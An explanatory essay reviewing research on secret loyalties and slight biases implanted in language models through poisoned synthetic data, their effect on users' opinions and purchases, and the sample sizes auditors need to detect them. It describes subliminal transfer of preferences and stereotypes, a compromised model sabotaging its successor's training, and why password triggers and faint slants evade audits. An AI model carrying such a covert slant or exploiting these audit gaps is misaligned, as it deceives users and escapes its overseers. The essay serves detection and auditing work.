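Draganov and colleagues then audited the students that favoured Reagan. Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger also used, barely distinguished them from an untampered model. On a ten-point scale of how much a model needs attention, the tampered students scored 6.2 to 7.8 and the untampered model scored 6.4. Asking each model simple questions about its favourite thing and its loyalties worked better. Another AI model, used to judge whether something was off, flagged every evaluation of the tampered students and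 30% of the evaluations of the untampered model.

The judge seldom identified what it had detected. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, in 30% for Gemma-3 and never for the other two students. For OLMo-2, it never identified the fault as a steered preference. All four students were compared with a single Gemma-3 model, so the judge may have been reacting partly to their clipped style or to differences between model families. With the triggered version, simple questions led the judge to flag a model in 0% to 80% of evaluations, but it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

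These preferences were also very strong. When Gemma-3 wrote the training data, all four student models named Reagan in at least 74% of answers. An audit that can barely identify a preference of that size would be very unlikely to identify one of only two percentage points.

The students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, are a cruder sign of tampering. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean data from Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned versions. Poisoned data from GPT-4.1 did less damage, with scores of 56% to 63% compared with 70% for the clean twin. Someone who had the clean twins could have seen from these scores that something was wrong, without asking about presidents.

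### Social bias from harmless-looking stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose targets closer to real harm: the stereotypes that Muslims are dangerous, that poor people are lazy, that Black people are athletic rather than intelligent, and that men are natural leaders. They primed a teacher model with one stereotype, had it write stories or computer code, and filtered out anything that referred to the group. They then fine-tuned a separate student model on each dataset.

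They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people in ambiguous situations. A question may ask which of two people committed a crime when nothing in the text settles it, so the right answer is always "unknown". Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model gives the stereotyped answer and *a* the share on which it gives the opposite one. The score multiplies the direction of the errors by their frequency:

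(*s* − *a*)/(*s* + *a*) × (*s* + *a*) × 100 = (*s* − *a*) × 100

The score is the percentage of questions given the stereotyped answer minus the percentage given the opposite answer. A model that gives the stereotyped answer to 30% of questions, the opposite answer to 10% and "unknown" to the rest therefore scores 20. The score isn't quite an amplitude, because it can rise through more stereotyped answers, fewer opposite ones, or both.

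These are the average rises over the four stereotypes:

| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

Mistral's 2.5 may not show a slight slant, though it looks like one, because Cho and colleagues tested the students at several stages of training and averaged the *highest* rise for each stereotype. If scores vary by chance from stage to stage, the highest of several will tend to be above zero even when the training data have no effect.

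The result can depend heavily on which stage of training is measured. For Mistral students trained on stories written by a Llama teacher, the average rise was 6.6 after three passes through the data but only 1.3 after six. The later average is small because the four students had moved in different directions. The one trained on the stereotype of Muslims had risen by 23.2, while the one trained on the stereotype of poor people had fallen by 18.2. Under the method of highest values, this last student counts as a rise of 3.2.

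The shift could also happen very quickly. A single pass through the stories took one Llama student's score for Muslims from 2.4 to 42.7, and five more passes added only about six points. This gives some reason to worry that a slant might grow too abruptly to stop near 52%. However, Draganov and colleagues found that mixing in clean data weakened the preferences they had implanted, which suggests that intermediate strengths are possible. Their finding doesn't show whether anyone could predict the strength in advance.

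### The same slant on different prompts

Cho and colleagues also tested Llama students with open questions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was biased. This gives some idea of how evenly the slants spread over prompts. All the figures below are changes after six passes:

| Stereotype | Change in BBQ score | Change in share of biased free-text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | +46.3 | +26.4 points |
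| Black people as athletic | +16.4 | +49.6 points |
| Poor people as lazy | +14.7 | +61.6 points |

The columns use different measures, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the order of the stereotypes is reversed. The stereotype that looked strongest in multiple-choice questions was the weakest in free text. An investigator who used only one format could badly misjudge which slant to worry about, and a manipulator who tuned a slant on one format could find that its strength is unexpectedly different in the other.

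Cho and colleagues conclude that the bias is targeted. After three passes, the Llama student's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7, while its average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. In other cases, the change was less confined to the target group. The score for men rose by 16.0 in another Llama student, but the average for other gender groups also rose by 8.4. In the student trained to associate poor people with laziness, the score for rich people fell by 15.8.

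In seven of the eight reported comparisons, the non-target groups moved by more than 2 points on average, in one direction or the other. These movements are small next to a shift of 32 points, so "targeted" is a fair description. If the intended shift were only 2 points, side effects of this size would usually exceed it. The side effects might shrink along with the slant, but none of these experiments tested that. The averages could also hide a large movement in one group if other groups moved in the opposite direction.

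### Side effects and screening

Cho and colleagues report that the students' general abilities barely changed, with differences of around 0.1 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and programming. But these figures are hard to make sense of as percentage points. The mathematics test, GSM8K, has 1,319 problems, so one more mistake lowers a score by about 0.08 points, yet two of the three students reportedly fell by 0.03 and 0.05. The figures are more plausible as fractions, which would mean that accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points in mathematics and by 3 to 12 in science. Ordinary testing might well have caught drops of that size.

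The researchers also tried to detect biased data before training. They measured how much more probable each example became when they gave a model the suspected stereotype as an instruction, and compared this with the increase from 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes being powerful and unpredictable. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but it works only if the investigator already suspects the right stereotype.

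Cho and colleagues say that stronger biases are easier to detect, which would make a slight slant harder to find. Their results only partly support this. The test flagged all six datasets about Muslims, which had the largest effect on students. However, it flagged only one of the six about men as leaders, which shifted students by 13.5 on average, and five of the six about Black people, which shifted them by 9.5.

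### Why this is not yet a two-point slant

None of these researchers set a small amplitude in advance and tried to hit it. They wanted to show that an attack works, and a large effect is better evidence of that, so a small shift was usually a disappointment. Cho and colleagues, for instance, also tried to implant reversed stereotypes, such as that poor people are diligent, but the share of replies judged biased rose by only 2.4 to 4.6 points. They had not aimed for so small a rise, and they attribute it to the model having learned little in pretraining that supports the reversed stereotypes.

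Stories from a teacher with weakened safety training raised the average bias score by 4.7 points even when the teacher had no stereotype to follow. Mathematical exercises from a teacher that did have a stereotype lowered Llama's scores by 4.0 to 26.8 points after three passes. A manipulator aiming for a 2-point shift would have to allow for these effects, as would a defender trying to work out what caused one. Draganov and colleagues mostly trained one student per condition because of the cost, so their results can't show how much scores would vary if the same run were repeated.

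The researchers' questions also differ from the requests a principal would want to influence. When a model is asked to name its favourite country in five words, it has no other information to use, so a weak preference can decide the answer. A real purchasing request comes with prices, delivery times and a buyer's instructions. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether a student that favours the United Kingdom would also recommend a British supplier.

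Cho and colleagues came closer to a decision of that kind. They asked one of their most biased students to choose a chief executive from a man and a woman with identical qualifications, and it recommended the man, saying he would have a more commanding presence. This single selected example shows that an implanted slant can affect a consequential recommendation, but not how often it would. The student also explained its choice, which an assistant with a two-point lean towards supplier A would not need to do.

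## What can a slight slant achieve across many users?

A slight slant does very little to any one user, so its value to a principal depends on how many decisions it touches. The expected number of changed choices is

*N* × *d* × *c*

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *d* is the amplitude and *c* is the share of users who follow the output. Suppose the purchasing assistant makes 10 million recommendations between suppliers A and B. A slant of 2 points switches about 200,000 of them from B to A. If half of the buyers comply, then 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100,000 orders go to A instead of B.

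If orders would otherwise split evenly, A's share rises from 50% to 51%. A company that places 100 of these orders a year sends one more to A, on average, and has no reason to find that odd. A slant of 0.2 points over 100 million recommendations would win A just as many orders but be much harder to detect.

Some buyers would have chosen A anyway, so buying from A after the assistant recommends it doesn't always count as following the recommendation. We therefore define *c* as the probability of buying from A when the assistant recommends A, minus the probability of buying from A when it recommends B. If those probabilities are 75% and 25%, *c* is 50%, even though 75% of buyers do what the assistant suggests.

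*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that allows a rough estimate of *c*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed, which makes *c* about 32%. At that rate, the slant towards supplier A would move about 65,000 orders. But the participants had already chosen an answer before they saw the system's, and little depended on it. Buyers might follow the assistant more often if they consult it before making up their minds, and less often if they know both suppliers well.

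According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The university attributes this to the summaries' more positive framing, although summaries also differ from reviews in length and style.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. They assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the answers with none. These ratings don't measure purchases, so they don't provide a value for *c*, but they do suggest that a company could steer customers without making its assistant seem worse.

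### Experiments with biased assistants

Most experiments on biased language models have measured opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of one side, either that social media is good or that it is bad. The bias was deliberately strong, and 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

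Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The bias moved people's writing by about 0.5 standard deviations and their survey answers by about 0.2. The control group had no assistant, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bias from the effect of writing with help. However, the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, which help alone could not explain.

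Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a study of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 of them took part in a first experiment on standardised testing in schools. Biased suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but the researchers found a shift among them too, so counting accepted suggestions would miss some of the influence.

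The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded each participant's opinion weeks in advance. Opinions moved towards the assistant's position, but the control group's did not.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. This bias was strong too. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

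In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget between four services, discussed their plan with the model, and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. A typical participant exchanged only about five messages with the model.

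The other task measured opinions on obscure political topics and gave less uniform results. The conservative version reduced support for liberal causes in both parties, but the liberal version had no detectable effect on that support compared with the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues found that the neutral version, despite appearing neutral on a questionnaire, also made people more liberal on these topics, which left little room for the liberal version to shift them further.

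*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a slight slant. In the study, 1,912 people read summaries of two episodes in American history, a general strike in Seattle and a series of student protests. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default style or with a deliberate political framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

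| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries, which nobody had asked to be politically slanted, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. For a principal, this means that a text can move opinion without containing a false statement that a fact-checker could catch. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with the model's existing lean.

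### Noticing the bias

Many people did not notice even these strong biases. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced. When Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model was biased, 54% of those who had talked to a biased version said yes, which is barely better than guessing between yes and no.

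Noticing the bias did not seem to protect participants in Fisher and colleagues' study either, though the researchers caution that their sample may have been too small to show a difference. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons, but this is too little evidence to show that teaching people about AI would help.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

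Labels on advertisements did not work much better. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements even when the chatbot labelled them. The labels made people trust the chatbot less, but that does not show that the advertisements influenced them less.

A warning would help even less against the slanted purchasing assistant. A buyer who knew that it leaned 2 points towards A still couldn't tell which recommendations would otherwise have gone to B.

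### From a strong bias to a slight one

None of these experiments varied the strength of the bias in measured steps, so they can't show whether half the bias would have half the effect. Shu and colleagues compared a stronger slant with a weaker one, the default framing, but they didn't measure how much weaker it was.

How well the results carry over depends on what a slight slant changes. The purchasing assistant recommends either A or B, so a slight slant makes recommendations of A slightly more common without making any of them weaker. If each buyer asks once and *c* stays the same, the total effect is therefore proportional to the amplitude.

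An assistant that writes about politics might instead tilt every answer barely perceptibly. A faint tilt in wording might have a proportionally faint effect, or readers might not respond at all until it reaches a certain strength. The effect of repeated use is also uncertain. Someone who receives 50 suggestions from a writing assistant with a two-point slant sees about 26 on one side and 24 on the other, and the 24 may cancel most of the influence of the 26. Jakesch and colleagues' participants, by contrast, hardly ever saw the opposing side.

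By a rough calculation from their result, a manipulator would gain little from a slight slant even if effects did shrink in proportion. Their assistant supported one side in 86% of its sentences, and 8% were balanced. A model with the same share of balanced sentences that argued both sides equally often would support each side in 46%. The assistant's slant was therefore about 40 points, and it moved the share of people who approved of social media by 10 points. A slant of 2 points would then move that share by half a point, or 5,000 people in every million users.

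An experiment would need roughly 140,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. The largest group in Jakesch and colleagues' study had 508. Evidence about slight slants must therefore come from extrapolation or from companies that can observe millions of users.

Extrapolating from the published effects may also give estimates that are too high. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review arguing that typical effect sizes in psychology are inflated because striking results are more likely to be published. Shu and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues registered their studies in advance, which reduces this problem.

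How long the effects last matters even more. Jakesch and colleagues, Fisher and colleagues, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues all measured opinions soon after exposure. Jakesch and colleagues call the shift they caused "likely transient" in their ethics discussion, but they also argue that a weak bias could add up because people will use the same model repeatedly.

The effects of repeated sessions may or may not add up, depending on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose each session moves a user's opinion by an amount *s*, and a fraction *r* of any shift survives until the next session. After many sessions the total shift approaches *s*/(1 − *r*). If half survives, the total is twice the effect of one session, and if nine-tenths survives, it is ten times. If nothing survives, the effects don't accumulate, however often the user comes back. The experiment with the faces is some evidence for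 accumulation, since participants became more biased over 300 trials with a biased system, but it didn't measure *r* for opinions about politics or suppliers over weeks.

The participants were also largely cut off from other influences. Real buyers get price quotes, hear from B's sales staff and remember late deliveries, while voters talk to relatives and watch the news. People may also use several models that lean in different directions. These influences could be much stronger than a slight slant, but the slant still affects the total across users unless they push the other way.

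Older media offer better evidence of lasting influence. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, even though the country had plenty of competing news. This makes it harder to dismiss the influence of sustained slant as a laboratory effect. But Fox News is a strongly partisan channel that people watch for hours, so the estimate is weak evidence for the effect of a two-point bias.

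### Totals and single acts

A slant suits decisions that are numerous and interchangeable, such as supplier orders, loan applications or product searches. It can also matter in a close election. If 100,000 of 10 million voters switched from the leading candidate to the other, the gap would change by 200,000 votes, enough to reverse a lead of just under 2 points. No experiment has shown that a slight slant could switch that many voters.

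A slant is nearly useless for bringing about a single decisive act. In catastrophic scenarios from the literature on secret loyalties, a model helps to develop its successor and tampers with the training so that the new model serves the same principal. Suppose this requires ten separate choices to go the principal's way, each with an even chance of doing so without a slant. All ten would go that way about once in 1,024 attempts, or about once in 690 if a slant raised each chance by two percentage points. The principal would need a model that recognised the opportunity and made all ten choices deliberately, which is a discrete behaviour.

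A model could also attempt a complete act of sabotage on 2% of occasions, which would give it about an even chance of at least one attempt in 35 opportunities. But each attempt would be recognisable as sabotage, and a single one could expose the model.

Some researchers see gradual influence as the greater danger. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using one biased model could shift a population's position on a policy. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects of the history summaries "modest" but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Jakesch and colleagues add that other people read what users write with a biased model, and that this text may end up in the training data of later models. On this view, the influence could spread well beyond the model's users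 without any single incident to prompt an investigation.

The argument for worrying more about discrete acts is that they can be more severe and harder to undo. A company that discovers a slanted purchasing assistant can replace it, and the 100,000 orders diverted to A still went to a good supplier. A compromised successor model might help train the next one and be running much of the developer's work before anyone checks it. One successful act could be enough, whereas a slant has to keep working for months, which gives auditors more and more outputs to examine.

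This second argument is more convincing for the worst outcomes, since the experiments provide little evidence that a slight slant could give anyone control of a company or a government. But a slant is a less demanding attack, because it needs no judgement from the model, and it can benefit an attacker in ordinary commercial use. The two attacks also need different defences, because a developer can have several people check the few decisions that shape a successor model, but nobody can check 10 million supplier recommendations by hand.

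## How many outputs must be examined to detect a slight slant?

To have a good chance of detecting a slant of two percentage points towards supplier A, an auditor needs about 9,800 answers from the purchasing assistant and another 9,800 from an untampered one. Detecting a one-point slant takes four times as many. Both figures assume that the auditor asks about the right suppliers and has a sound baseline.

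The auditor collects *n* answers from each model and compares the shares that name A. Let *p* be the baseline probability of naming A and *d* the amplitude, both written as fractions, so that *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.02. Two identical models would still give slightly different shares, because each share comes from a finite number of outputs. This *sampling noise* shrinks as the auditor draws more of them. The usual measure of it is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a single share as √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The squares add when we subtract one share from another, so the standard error of the difference is

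SE = √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*)

(The slanted model's own probability is *p* + *d*, but near 50% this barely changes the result.)

The auditor then chooses two error rates. If the test may wrongly flag an untampered model 5% of the time, it should flag a difference of more than *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors in either direction. The other choice is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a shift of a given size when the shift exists. For 80% power, the true shift has to lie *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a measured difference falls short of the true one by more than that only 20% of the time. The smallest shift that the test can reliably detect is therefore *d* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × SE. Solving for *n* gives

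*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *p*(1−*p*)/*d*²

With these error rates and *p* = 0.5, this is 3.92/*d*². If the auditor already knows the baseline exactly, only the suspect model's answers contribute noise, so the factor of 2 disappears and 1.96/*d*² outputs from the suspect model are enough.

| Amplitude | Outputs from each of two models | Outputs from the suspect model, baseline known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 196 |
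| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 0.1 points | 3.92 million | 1.96 million |

In 9,800 answers each, the untampered assistant names A about 4,900 times and the slanted one about 5,096 times. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 70, and the auditor flags a gap of more than 137.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same rule of 2.8 standard errors to state the smallest change in a model's tendencies that his tests could detect. He notes that an auditor who worries more about passing an unsafe model should choose a higher power. With the same amount of data, raising the power to 95% makes the smallest detectable shift 1.29 times as large. Keeping that shift at two percentage points takes about 16,200 outputs per model.

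### Why one answer carries almost no evidence

The ratio of 1.04 between the two assistants' chances of naming A is the *likelihood ratio* of that answer, and it determines how far an auditor should revise the odds of tampering. An auditor who starts at 50% should move to 51% after an answer naming A, or to 49% after an answer naming B, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.96.

Most of these revisions cancel out. If 100 answers split 52 to 48, as we would expect from the slanted assistant, they multiply the odds by 1.04⁵² × 0.96⁴⁸, or about 1.08. Raising the odds by a factor of 20 takes about 3,700 answers on average. Halving the slant halves both the weight of each answer and the surplus of As over Bs, so each answer carries a quarter as much evidence, which is why *d* is squared in the formula.

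Now suppose a tampered assistant occasionally claims, falsely, that B has gone bankrupt, but only when it would otherwise have recommended B. If no untampered assistant ever makes this claim, seeing it once is enough to detect the tampering. If the claim appears in a fraction *q* of the audited outputs, the chance of missing it in *n* outputs is (1−*q*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*qn*). This chance falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3, so examining about 3/*q* outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

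With *q* = 0.001, the false claim moves one recommendation in 1,000 from B to A, as does a slant of 0.1 points. The auditor needs 3,000 outputs to find the claim and 1.96 million to find the slant, even with a known baseline. These figures understate the difference, because the first gives a 95% chance of success and the second only 80%. At an average influence of 10 points, the auditor needs 30 outputs for the claim and 196 for the slant. The gap widens as the influence shrinks, because the number of outputs needed grows with 1/*q* for the claim and 1/*d*² for the slant.

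### Passwords, rare answers and false alarms

In the 3/*q* rule, *q* is the share of audited outputs that show the behaviour. If a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, detecting the behaviour takes 3 million outputs, more than are needed to detect the slant of 0.1 points. If the trigger is a password that only the principal types, *q* is zero and the rule gives no finite number.

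A slant of a given amplitude is easier to detect when it affects something the model rarely writes than when it affects an even choice, because the factor *p*(1−*p*) is largest at 50%. Suppose an untampered assistant warns of legal trouble at supplier B in 0.1% of its answers, and tampering raises this to 0.2%. The amplitude is again 0.1 points, but an auditor who knows the baseline needs only about 10,000 outputs, in which the untampered assistant would give about 10 warnings and the slanted one about 20. Each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. Without a known baseline, the auditor needs about 23,000 outputs from each model, still far fewer than the 3.92 million needed for an even choice.

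With false alarms, detecting a discrete behaviour can take almost as many outputs as detecting a slant. Untampered models also produced loyal-looking output in Lamerton and Roger's audits, so a single instance there would not have proved tampering. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary outputs. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of outputs then raises the flagged share from 1% to about 1.1%. Even if the auditor knows the judge's error rate exactly, detecting that rise takes about 80,000 outputs, compared with 3,000 without false alarms.

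### Ways to need fewer outputs

An auditor can give both models the same requests and compare their answers request by request. Miller recommends this pairing because it cancels the noise that comes from which questions the auditor happened to ask. How much it helps depends on how much the requests differ. If the models are equally likely to answer A or B on every request, all the noise comes from chance in the individual answers, and pairing removes none of it. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a given answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, and differences between questions account for a third of the variance. If both models agreed about which requests favour A, pairing would remove that third, and detecting the two-point slant would take about 6,500 answers per model.

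An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can reduce the number of outputs much further. Thousands of sampled answers only estimate a probability that the model has already computed. The auditor could instead read 50% from one assistant and 52% from the other on a single request. The remaining noise is the variation in the shift between requests. If the shift averaged 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), then 7.84 × (5/2)² = 49 requests to each model would be enough.

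*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging that randomness away made it possible to detect differences several times smaller, which gives some reason to expect large gains in sensitivity in practice.

There are two obstacles to reading probabilities. First, Miller's method applies only to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, since otherwise the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. Second, only some public services reveal probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

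The number of answers needed also depends on the requests, and is smallest when the assistant is undecided. If the tampering multiplies the odds of naming A by 1.083 on every request, it raises a 50% chance to 52%, but a 95% chance to only about 95.4%. Detecting the second shift takes more than 50,000 answers per model, even though answers at 95% are less noisy.

Chauvin and colleagues make much stronger use of inputs on which a model's two most probable next tokens are tied. They adjust the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Near zero, the model nearly always writes its most probable next token, unless two are tied. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes undetectable on inputs with one clear favourite but ever easier to detect on tied inputs, because almost any change breaks the tie. After taking reference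 samples, their test needs only 15 short outputs per check. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, the altered model scored higher on the test than an unaltered one about 87% of the time.

This test needs very few outputs, but it detects any change, regardless of whom it favours. At a temperature of zero, an assistant whose probability of naming A is 52% names A every time, so ten answers would be enough to distinguish it from an assistant with an exact tie. A harmless update that moved the probability to 50.01% would have the same effect. An auditor looking for a slant would have to collect many near-ties and check whether the assistant names A more often than B.

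Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. In one of his examples, the average score moves from 67% to 75%, a shift four times as large as our slant. A low temperature suits an auditor checking whether a model has changed, but an auditor measuring the size of a slant should use the same temperature as customers.

Leaving the number of outputs open also helps. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, gives the baseline model and the suspect model one prompt at a time, and bets that their behaviour differs. The test stops and flags the suspect model when the stake passes 1/α, where α is the permitted false positive rate, so a 5% rate requires the stake to pass 20.

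In a simple version of the test for the supplier example, with a known baseline of 50%, each answer naming A multiplies the stake by 1.04 and each answer naming B multiplies it by 0.96. With the slanted assistant, the stake reaches 20 after about 3,700 answers on average. With an untampered one, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. A test of fixed size that looked only for slants towards A would need about 3,900 answers for 80% power and 6,800 for 95%. The reduction is modest for a slant of the expected size, but an assistant that always named A would fail after 77 answers. Auditors seldom know the size of the slant beforehand, so the published test uses a neural network that learns how to bet. It also lets the auditor ignore differences smaller than a chosen tolerance.

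### What drives the number up

Kaplan's experiments show what an audit of ordinary size can detect. He asked models 30 questions about whether they would decline extra resources or powers for themselves, with six wordings of each question and two answers to each wording. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, declined about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B declined about 63% of the time, and the test could detect only changes of at least 8 to 11 points. The difference is largely due to the factor *p*(1−*p*), which is larger at 63% than at 95%.

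Reducing Llama's figure from 10.8 points to 2 would take about 29 times as many questions, or roughly 875. With six wordings of each question and two answers to each wording, that is about 10,500 answers from each model, close to what the formula predicts. But related questions can carry much less information than independent ones. Miller found standard errors up to three times as large once he allowed for questions that came in groups, and offsetting a threefold increase takes nine times as many questions.

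Scoring errors have a smaller effect on the number of outputs needed. Checking which supplier an assistant named doesn't require a judge, but scoring free-text answers usually does. Kaplan's automated classifier agreed with reviewers on 96% of clear replies. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a 4% error rate would shrink a two-point slant to 1.84 points and raise the number of outputs needed by about 18%. In Kaplan's comparisons, the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so he recommends adding questions before improving the scorer.

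Testing a model in the wrong setting can raise the number of outputs needed far more than any of these factors. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice. The share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 30 percentage points lower after the harmful training when reasoning was switched off, but only 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise, when it was switched on. An auditor who tested only with reasoning on could therefore examine thousands of outputs and miss a shift that a few dozen would reveal with reasoning off. These models had become more self-serving in general but did not favour anyone in particular, so Kaplan's results leave open whether reasoning would also hide a lean towards a supplier.

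### Testing many possible principals

So far the auditor has known to ask about A. With a list of 2,000 possible principals, an ordinary 5% test would flag about 100 of them by chance in a perfectly even-handed model. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each principal then gets a false-positive rate of 0.0025%, which raises *z*₁ from 1.96 to about 4.2. The outputs needed for each principal grow by a factor of

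(4.2 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.3

For a two-point slant, that means about 32,000 outputs per model for each principal instead of 9,800.

The correction itself requires surprisingly few additional outputs, because large chance deviations are so rare that a slightly higher threshold excludes most of them. Even a million candidates would raise the factor only to about 5. The number of outputs could grow much more because every principal may need its own questions. If no answer could serve for two principals, testing all 2,000 would take about 64 million outputs from each model.

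Skipping the correction for multiple comparisons can mislead. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for comparing language models, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant after this correction. According to the paper, a gap of two points on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

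### Few strong signals or many weak ones

An auditor searching many subjects also doesn't know how many of them the tampering affects. Suppose supplier requests fall into 25 equally common subjects, such as steel, paper and transport. One assistant leans two points towards A in all of them, while another always chooses A for steel and chooses evenly in the rest. Both have an average slant of two points, so with a known baseline, an auditor who pools all the answers needs about 4,900 of them to detect either.

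If the auditor looks at each subject separately, 12 answers per subject, or 300 in total, will expose the steel assistant. All 12 of its answers about steel will name A, while an even-handed assistant has only about a 1% chance of giving 12 identical answers in even one of the 25 subjects. But this method is nearly useless against the uniform slant, which hardly changes the chance of 12 identical answers. The best method therefore depends on whether the slant is uniform or confined to one subject, which the auditor doesn't know.

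Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study the general form of this problem. They consider *n* test scores, each measured in standard errors. If nothing is wrong, all the scores scatter around 0. Otherwise, a small fraction ε of them scatter around some higher value μ, and nobody knows which ones. Donoho and Jin mention covert communications as one application, where a few radio frequencies carry slightly more power than they should. For an auditor, each score could be the result for one subject or one possible principal.

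To study the hard cases, Donoho and Jin write the fraction as ε = *n*^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and the strength as μ = √(2*r* log *n*). A larger β means fewer affected scores, and a larger *r* means a stronger effect in each. Drawing on earlier work by Ingster, they give a *detection boundary*:

- ρ\*(β) = β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- ρ\*(β) = (1 − √(1−β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

As *n* grows, some test separates the two cases almost perfectly if *r* is above ρ\*(β), but every test fails if *r* is below it. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states the same problem for any pair of distributions, so the scores need not follow a bell curve.

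With 10,000 subjects, the results look roughly like this:

| Subjects affected | Shift needed in each, in standard errors | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 | 0.03 | average of all scores |
| 40 | 1.4 | higher criticism |
| 10 | 2.1 | higher criticism or largest score |
| 1 | 4.3 | largest score |

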